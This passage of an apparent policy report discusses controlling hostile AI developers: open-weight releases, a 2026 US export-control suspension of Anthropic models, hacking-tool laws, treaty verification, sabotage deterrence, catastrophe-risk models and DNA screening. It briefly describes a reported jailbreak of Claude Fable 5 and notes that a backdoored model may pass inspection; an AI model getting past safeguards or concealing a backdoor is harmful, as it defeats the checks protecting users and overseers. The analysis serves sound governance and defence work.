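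Competition can also encourage companies to release weights. An Amazon vice-president says in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) that Amazon released Ergo partly because it saw no American open-weight model from a company with its reputation. If American companies stopped releasing weights, users could still download Chinese models, so a restriction in one country would remove few dangerous abilities from the world unless that country's open-weight models were clearly ahead.

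The case for withholding weights is strongest when a model has a dangerous ability that no earlier open-weight model has. A company that waits six months can still publish the weights, but it can't take them back once it has released them.

### Attempts to restrict access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held it back over fears of misuse, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

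In June, Anthropic released the same kind of model more widely in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public but passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a limited group.

The US government stopped both within days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The directive told it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on its own staff. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, but it kept its other models available. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a US official confirmed that the Commerce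 Department had issued the order. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The letter didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the jailbreak involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It warned that the standard behind this order would halt nearly all new releases.

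Anthropic had just lost its main product when it made its claims about the jailbreak, so it was not a neutral source. Its point about other models still matters for judging the order as a defence, because if GPT-5.5 could do the same work, a hostile user lost very little when Fable 5 became unavailable.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

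The suspension shows how quickly a government can withdraw a hosted model, even one with hundreds of millions of users. No government could do the same with open weights. Four days after the order, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. The White House later set up a voluntary framework to review some closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not cover open-weight models so far.

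OpenAI chose to restrict particular functions instead of the whole model. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This approach keeps the model useful for most people, but it relies on the filter recognising harmful requests and on the testers keeping their access secure.

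### Which hostile developers these controls reach

The controls delay some hostile developers much longer than others. The times below are rough estimates from the figures in this section.

| Hostile developer | Control that reaches him | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a leading model privately | Records of chip sales and searches for large data centres | From about seven months to about four years after companies first reach that level |
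| Submits a model with a backdoor | Inspection as a condition of getting chips or customers | As long as he needs approval, though the backdoor may pass inspection |
| Adapts downloaded weights | A decision not to publish them | Three to eight months, until another developer publishes a similar model |
| Adapts stolen weights | Security at the company that trained them | Until the theft |
| Adapts a hosted model | Limited access and account bans | Three to eight months, until he can download a similar model |
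| Acts for a state | Export controls and protection of weights | Until the state has enough chips of its own or steals a model |

The estimate for private training is based on how long the number of chips needed would take to fall from 160,000 to about 2,000, which a well-funded group could obtain. If the number halves every eight months, this takes a little over four years. Comparing Grok 4 with Kimi K2.5 suggests that a drop this large can happen in under seven months, if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is right.

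Large data centres are the easiest to control, but few of the hostile developers in this report need one. People who download a model are the hardest to stop, because they need only a handful of chips and can copy the weights as often as they like. Keeping a new model on a company's servers delays them by several months. Closing its most dangerous functions to the public as well can extend the delay, because people trying to imitate the model then have less to learn from.

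A state can wait out the same delay, or end it early by stealing the weights. If it makes its own chips, it can also train a model in a data centre that foreign inspectors can see but have no right to enter.

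## Use criminal law and international agreements

Foreign inspectors can enter a state's data centre only if the state lets them in, which usually takes a treaty. Police also need legal powers to search a building or seize a server in their own country. A ban alone does little to stop a hostile developer, who already means to break the law. But a law can let police arrest him before he hurts anyone. It can also put duties on the companies that sell him chips, host his models or move his money, and most of them have a reason to comply because they want to stay in business.

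Courts can also judge motive, which no checking procedure can do. A prosecutor can show a jury a ransomware gang's messages, advertisements and payments.

### The crime of making a hacking tool

The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe drew up and about 80 countries have joined. Members must make hacking a crime and help each other collect electronic evidence. Article 6 deals with people who make, sell, import, distribute or obtain tools for hacking. It requires a country to punish them if three things are true:

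- Somebody designed or adapted the tool mainly for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems.
- The person acted deliberately and without legal authority.
- The person intended somebody to use the tool for one of those crimes.

Possessing such a tool with the same intent is also an offence, though countries may opt out of most of Article 6. The article expressly excludes work with no criminal purpose, such as authorised security testing.

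The word "mainly" was a compromise. According to their explanatory report, reprinted with the treaty in Council of Europe (2025), the drafters considered covering only tools with no legitimate use, but decided that this would be too hard to prove in court. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal could use, because that would include much of what security professionals work with.

Article 6 fits some harmful AI systems well. The maker of exploit_agent, which wrote and launched attacks by itself, would have trouble arguing that the system had another main purpose. A company that releases a general-purpose model is outside the article, even if criminals regularly use the model. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests is a harder case. The person who does it might want the model for fiction or security research, so a prosecutor would need other evidence of intent.

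The article also covers only crimes against computers and data. A model trained to design biological viruses would fall under laws on biological weapons, if any law covered it.

### The UN convention and its critics

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime contains a similar offence and could extend it to countries outside the Budapest system, such as Russia. It is not yet in force, and UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, says that 40 states must become parties before it takes effect. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reports 95 signatures but only three ratifications by November 2026. Viet Nam News described Vietnam as the third to ratify, in April, so no other state had joined in the following six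 months.

The United States did not sign the convention in Hanoi, and The Record quoted the State Department as saying it "continues to review the treaty". Russia proposed the convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) explains that Moscow asked for it to include offences such as subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the resulting treaty is about hacking and fraud, and Russia now plans to ratify it with reservations.

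Human-rights groups object most to the rules on sharing evidence. These apply to any "serious crime", which the convention defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If a government punishes criticism of its leader with five years in prison, it could ask another country for the critic's emails. The other country can refuse in some circumstances, but the safeguards depend heavily on each country's own law. Security researchers add that the convention lets countries punish unauthorised access without proof of harmful intent.

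The treaty's members will also have to decide who may observe how they apply it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on a role for outside organisations. Some proposals would restrict what those organisations may say about particular countries.

A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and Anjum and Abdalla describe Chinese and Russian proposals to include AI offences. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees the meeting as another chance for Russia to promote state control of information. A treaty that made harmful AI a crime without defining harm narrowly would support such control, because a government could then prosecute the maker of a chatbot that helps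 dissidents.

### What policing has achieved

Two decades of such laws have not reduced the total losses that victims report. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives the FBI's figure for 2025 as $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before. Fraud made up 85 per cent of these losses. CyberScoop (2026) notes that the FBI counts only crimes reported to it, so the true total is higher, and part of the rise may come from better reporting.

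The same FBI report counted AI-related complaints for the first time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million. Those losses are about 4 per cent of the total and average about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the overall average. Many victims can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so the count is probably too low.

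The record on ransomware is better. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis estimates that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, down from $1.25 billion in 2023, though it expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. The gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but only 28 per cent of victims paid, the lowest share on record. Police contributed to the decline, though better backups would also lead fewer victims to pay.

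Police have also learned to take over criminals' servers, but the criminals often come back.

| Group | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet, a network that spread other malware | Police from eight countries took control of its servers in January 2021 | November 2021 |
| LockBit, a ransomware gang | An operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized its servers in February 2024 | Within a week |
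| Lumma, a program that steals passwords | Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 web addresses in May 2025 | Within weeks |
| DanaBot, a program that steals banking details | Police seized its servers in May 2025 | November 2025 |

A police operation can succeed even if the gang later returns. Police had embarrassed LockBit in front of the criminals who rented its software, and Chainalysis found that payments to the gang fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of 2024. Damage to a gang's reputation lasts longer than the loss of a few servers, because criminals have to trust each other to do business.

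The people behind these groups are harder to reach, partly because some live in countries that won't extradite them. American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with running LockBit, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. He remains out of reach because Russia does not extradite its citizens. Rostislav Panev, whom prosecutors charged with writing code for the same gang, lived in Israel, where police arrested him in August 2024. Israel extradited him to the United States the following March.

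Some states that serve as safe havens also commit crimes themselves. North Korea took about 59 per cent of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports that sanctioned entities received 694 per cent more cryptocurrency in 2025 than in 2024. Even when investigators can attribute a theft to a state with some confidence, they cannot arrest the state.

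AI could make attribution harder. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as how its programmers write code or the hours they work. An agent that writes new code for every attack and operates at all hours leaves fewer of these clues. It may leave other clues if it runs on a company's servers, as GTG-1002's agent did.

Taking down a server is also less useful against a copied model. LockBit needed a public website to threaten its victims and negotiate with them, so police had something to seize. If police seize the server of a developer who has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can start again on another machine the same day.

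### Britain's offence of making a harmful AI tool

Most laws against harmful AI punish what people do with it. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further for one kind of tool. Section 72 creates two linked offences in England and Wales concerning "CSA images" (indecent or prohibited images of children).

The first is "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images or helping to create them. The second is "to possess, supply or offer to supply" a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a model's weights, a small file that modifies a model, and a website that runs one for paying users.

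The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both. The offence also covers British citizens and companies who commit it abroad. If a company commits it with a director's consent, the director is guilty too.

People who possess or supply a tool have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Someone who received a tool without asking for it can avoid conviction for possession by getting rid of it within a reasonable time. Criminal investigators, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom also have defences. A hosting company is not liable if it didn't know what a user had stored and removes the tool promptly once it finds out. This gives sites that distribute models a reason to act on reports.

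Parliament has passed the offence, but the official text of late August 2026 showed that it was not yet in force. Under section 255, a government minister decides when it starts in England and Wales. The nearly identical Scottish and Northern Irish versions also need a decision by ministers or officials there. Until then, making the tool is not a crime, although using AI to make one of these images already is.

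According to a government factsheet on the Act (2026), its targets are offenders who take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, found one web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

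According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence's wording supports this, because a general image model can produce illegal images but its maker did not design it for that purpose. A court could still face a difficult case if a company kept selling its model knowing that most of its customers used it to produce such images.

A ban on a tool can also hinder safety testing. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says that developers could not check whether their models would produce child abuse images, because the test itself might break the law. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise companies and charities to run these tests.

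This offence is probably the best model for a law against hostile developers, but it would work less well for most other tools. Nobody outside law enforcement and authorised testing has a legitimate use for these images, so Parliament didn't have to separate good users from bad ones. A similar ban on AI that finds security flaws would also criminalise the people who fix them. To avoid that, the ban would need something like Article 6's intent requirement, which makes convictions harder. Section 99 of the same Act extends the approach to tools for making fake intimate images of people, which are also harmful in themselves.

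### Laws for developers whom regulators can find

The European Union's AI Act is instead mainly a set of rules for building and selling AI responsibly. Makers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model's training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its maker must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Makers that break these rules face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

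Fines based on turnover do little to deter a criminal who declares no turnover. The threshold would also miss some capable models, such as Kimi K2.5, although the European Commission can add a model to the list for other reasons. The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a state that builds an AI weapon.

California and New York have passed similar laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest developers must publish their safety plans, and all must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents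 within 72 hours.

SB 53 shows how a law about accidents can fail to cover a hostile act. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. Under that definition, a company that discovers a theft has no duty to tell the state until someone has been killed or injured, and by then the thief has had plenty of time to copy the weights.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, comes closer to targeting hostile developers. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. But its penalties are civil, so violators don't face prison under it. The state's attorney general must also give them 60 days to correct the violation before suing, which works much better for careless companies than for deliberate criminals such as ransomware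 gangs.

These laws help indirectly. Requiring companies to protect their model weights makes the weights harder to steal, and requiring them to look for misuse makes them more likely to notice an operation like GTG-1002's. California also protects some employees who report dangers, which helps if the hostile developer is an insider. None of these laws affect someone who trains or adapts a model privately.

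### Check whether a state keeps its promises

A government can't rely on its own courts to stop another government. It can negotiate a limit on AI development, but then each side has to know whether the other is cheating.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor.

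The 16-chip limit tightly restricts training. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But Amazon Ergo runs on eight, so anyone who has already downloaded it could keep using it without registering. The draft would slow the development of more dangerous models but do much less about existing ones.

An agreement like this would need several sources of information, since a state can deceive any one of them.

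| Source | What it can reveal | Technical requirement | Political requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The chips and sites a state admits to | Reliable serial numbers | The state agrees to declare them |
| Chip accounting | Chips that a factory made and nobody has declared | Chip identities that are hard to fake | Countries with chip factories open their records |
| Inspections | Whether a declared site matches its declaration | Monitoring equipment that the host can't tamper with | The host admits inspectors |
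| Intelligence | Undeclared sites and purchases | Satellites and access to communications | Other states are willing to act on secret evidence |
| Whistleblowers | Work that only the staff know about | A safe way to make contact | Another country protects them and their families |

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* serial numbers at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

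P = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. Inspectors who check 300 have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that some are missing. If the state has moved only 100, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Counting chips is therefore a good way to detect preparations for a large training run, but it is unlikely to reveal the handful that could run a finished model.

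Inspectors also have to learn what the chips are doing without seeing military secrets or a company's weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks for doing this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper about rules for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. A state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. They conclude that states could eventually verify such rules, but that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

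The layers that depend on people could start sooner because they need little new technology, but their record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Satellites did not reveal the programme's scale. Western governments learned it only after a whistleblower, the senior programme scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the signing.

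Better monitoring equipment would make a treaty easier to accept, since each side could check more while revealing less. But governments would still have to make the political decisions about whether to sign one and what to do when they catch another government cheating. The existing evidence on AI is discouraging. The US Congress has taken over a year and a half to get a much weaker rule, about the location of exported chips, into a defence bill.

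### Threaten to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that requires no treaty. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce a system able to dominate the other powers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

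The sabotage could escalate. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project, and might then use an insider or a hidden cyberattack to spoil the training. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Each government knows that its rivals can do this, so in theory none of them attempts such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the threat to deter terrorists, so they recommend keeping chips and weights out of terrorists' reach.

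Unlike every other measure in this section, deterrence works on a state that has agreed to nothing. But it requires the rival to notice a dangerous project in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in August 2025 that this is its central weakness, because governments watching data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods that needed far fewer chips. Kimi K2.5 used less computing power than Grok 4, which makes his concern more serious. A government could also misread the signs and attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence was still the best option.

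Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, think the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weak. In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, against a rival that may not have attacked anyone and may have nuclear weapons. A leader who doubts that the other side would take that risk has little reason to stop an AI project.

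Sabotage may also only cause a delay. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. Damage to a training run would delay a state and cost it money, but a finished model is a file, so attackers would have to destroy every copy.

Relying on sabotage could also make inspections harder to negotiate. A state that declares its data centres gives its rivals a list of targets, so the more it fears an attack, the more reason it has to hide them.

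## Estimate the remaining risk and protect the targets

Export controls, inspections and criminal law leave some hostile developers free to act. The remaining danger depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to try. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, used a simple model of this danger in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to examine how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it.

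### Many people with a small chance each

Let *N* be the number of people, groups or states that could destroy a civilisation with some technology, and *p* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them refrain for *T* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*NT*</sup>. Therefore

P(at least one use in *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*NT*</sup>.

| Capable actors (*N*) | Yearly chance for each (*p*) | Chance of a use in one year | Chance of a use in ten years |
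|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows *p*, and *N* is hard to estimate. Sotos looked for a rough upper limit on *N* in medical journals, where about 180,000 people had each written at least five articles on genetic techniques in eight years. He adds that far fewer people were engineering organisms.

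*N* includes only people who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a large enough scale. Designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, yet Sotos puts their *N* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a virus doesn't count unless they can also do the laboratory work. *p* covers accidents and incompetence as well as malice.

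The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that *N* stays constant, since abilities spread as models get cheaper and developers publish weights. If *N* starts at 10 and doubles every year, the chance of a use within ten years is 64 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if *N* stays at 10.

### What a 99 per cent defence is worth

People often argue that prevention must be perfect because one successful attack is enough. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a biosecurity system that works 99.9 per cent of the time can still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap.

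An imperfect defence can still remove most of the risk. In Sotos's model, stopping 99 per cent of attempts divides *p* by 100. With 1,000 capable actors, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. The benefit shrinks as the technology spreads, and if the number of capable actors reaches 100,000, the ten-year chance is 63 per cent again. If that number doubled every year, it would grow from 1,000 to 100,000 in less than seven years.

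Analysts also cannot confirm the 99 per cent in advance. As with a scanner's false alarms, they would need about 300 trials. Here, those would have to be real attempts that all failed, and nobody can collect such a record for attacks that could kill millions of people. Staged attacks are a substitute, but the testers may be less skilled or less patient than a real attacker.

The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose a defence has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that every attacker can use, and stops every attacker if it has no such flaw. The ten-year chance of at least one success is then about 0.6 per cent, slightly lower than before. But if the flaw exists, several attackers may succeed in quick succession, which would make recovery much harder.

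### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a more drastic conclusion from the same worry. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the materials.

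Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

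He also argues that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such a weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose the residual is 100,000 people who would certainly use the weapon, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is somewhere between 1 and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if more than 50,000 attackers are needed, which has a 6 per cent chance. Stopping 99 per cent of them leaves 1,000 attackers and still has only a 40 per cent chance of preventing disaster.

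A 99 per cent defence works much better in Sotos's model than in Bostrom's because Sotos's actors hardly ever attack, so a defence that stops most attempts will probably stop all of them. Bostrom's attackers are certain to try, and enough of them may remain despite the defence. A partial defence is therefore most valuable while attempts are rare.

For the worst cases, Bostrom concludes that states would need to be able to intercept almost anyone who starts to prepare an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He concludes that strong global governance would also be needed, since one state that refused to take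 part could put everyone at risk.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can do more and more damage. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing this for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, as it does in law. His demand for data is fair, but a record of past attacks would give little warning of a weapon that suddenly became easy to make.

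False alarms are a serious problem for the surveillance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other people, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for each attacker.

The system would also give enormous power to whoever ran it. Bostrom warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, enforce the views of an intolerant majority, and end political progress if the wrong people captured a world government. If the hostile developer were a state, it would operate the cameras itself. Oppressive monitoring might also radicalise people and enlarge the residual. The vulnerable-world argument is a good reason to look for black balls early, but it doesn't justify universal surveillance while cheaper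 and less dangerous defences remain unused.

### Prove the target safe

A defence at the target can lower *N* itself, because people whose attacks no longer work drop out of the count. It also puts verification to better use, since a hospital has good reason to want proof that outsiders can't take over its computers, while a hostile developer has none to prove his AI harmless. The hospital doesn't need to know who the attacker is or whether an AI wrote the attack. This is one reason to start with infrastructure, as Omohundro proposes.

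In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished proving that an operating-system kernel called seL4 meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. Testing had found 16 faults in that code, and the proof work found another 144. The proof took about 11 person-years, plus nine more for general tools and methods. At the same rate, proving all 40 million lines of Linux correct would take about 50,000 person-years. Engineers therefore use a small proven kernel to keep unproven programs apart, so a fault in one doesn't give an attacker control of the rest.

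DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, including Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional hackers broke into the original version easily. Engineers then rebuilt key parts of its software on seL4 and gave the hackers six weeks and control of one part of the onboard computer. The hackers could not get from there into the flight controls. This is good evidence that the approach works against skilled human attackers, though a state could spend longer than six weeks, and the hackers did not have today's AI.

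Hardware can block a class of attacks in programs that nobody has proved correct. An ordinary program refers to data by a bare memory address. CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, attaches limits to each address, and the processor blocks any access outside them. A program can narrow the limits but never widen them. In the array example, a CHERI processor would need no proof from the producer to stop the altered program when it tried to read past the end of the array, but it would not stop the program that returned the wrong total.

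The chip company Arm built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes a proof that Morello's instruction set prevents any program, whatever its code, from giving itself access to memory it couldn't already reach, except through defined handovers to another part of the system. The formal description of the instruction set had 210,000 lines, but the main proof took two people only about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. They found three flaws that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm fixed them before manufacture.

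The proof covers the design but not the physical chip, so it can't rule out attacks like rowhammer. It also doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing, and the software that manages memory still has to be trustworthy. Adoption is also slow. The CHERI project had been running for 12 years when the researchers reported the proof, and Morello was a prototype for evaluation.

### Repair the software already in use

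Most organisations can't replace their software with verified systems soon, but AI can help them repair what they have. In DARPA's 2025 contest, automated systems repaired 43 planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In April 2026, Mozilla reported that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

These numbers are large, but they don't measure how many flaws remain, and an attacker may need only one. Repairs also have to reach the affected machines. Firefox normally updates itself, but old hospital equipment may never get a repair.

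The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more optimistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that earlier tools for finding flaws automatically have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that internet attackers had the upper hand for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

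They consider early access for selected defenders, as in Project Glasswing, important but not enough. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help. Those places mainly lack people to test and install repairs, and a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't fix that shortage.

### Screen orders for DNA

The human body can't be patched like software, but someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to obtain its genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require these checks.

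Screening has been voluntary for most companies. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, calls it "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that checks cost money and delay some orders, so a company that skips them may win the business.

The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, summarises it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must:

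- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that a federal standards agency has verified;
- check customers' identities and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. Such a machine is close to the modest DNA machine Omohundro described, and the rule applies Russell's type-B idea to a much narrower product than a computer.

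The policy does not cover buyers who use only private money. NTI points out that a company serving only such buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement to these buyers. American rules also don't bind foreign companies, and ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34 per cent. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market.

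These gaps matter because attackers can choose their supplier. In June 2026, IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* proposed that over 80 per cent of providers should screen orders and customers, and that 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates these as goals for 2030. If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a company at random would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen could order from one of them, so the plan also calls for keeping attackers uncertain about which providers might let an order through.

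The screening software has been improving, but most of it looks for resemblance to known threats. AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different, and the protein may still work the same way. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four tools that had already been updated to detect such variants, using about 700,000 fragments from 5,505 dangerous proteins and AI-made variants of them. Two tools performed well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

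At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, so the choice of software matters. Wittmann and colleagues selected variants that most of the tools had already caught at full length. The results therefore show how well detection survives cutting a sequence into pieces, not how often the tools would catch designs across all possible variants.

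Screening will probably get harder as design tools improve. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated screening that might keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but predicts that new protein designs will gradually undermine it. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening sequences by what they are predicted to do instead of what they resemble, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say that no such tool is ready for everyday use, but that today's design tools seem largely unable to make the very unusual sequences that would require one.

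### Use the months before a capability spreads

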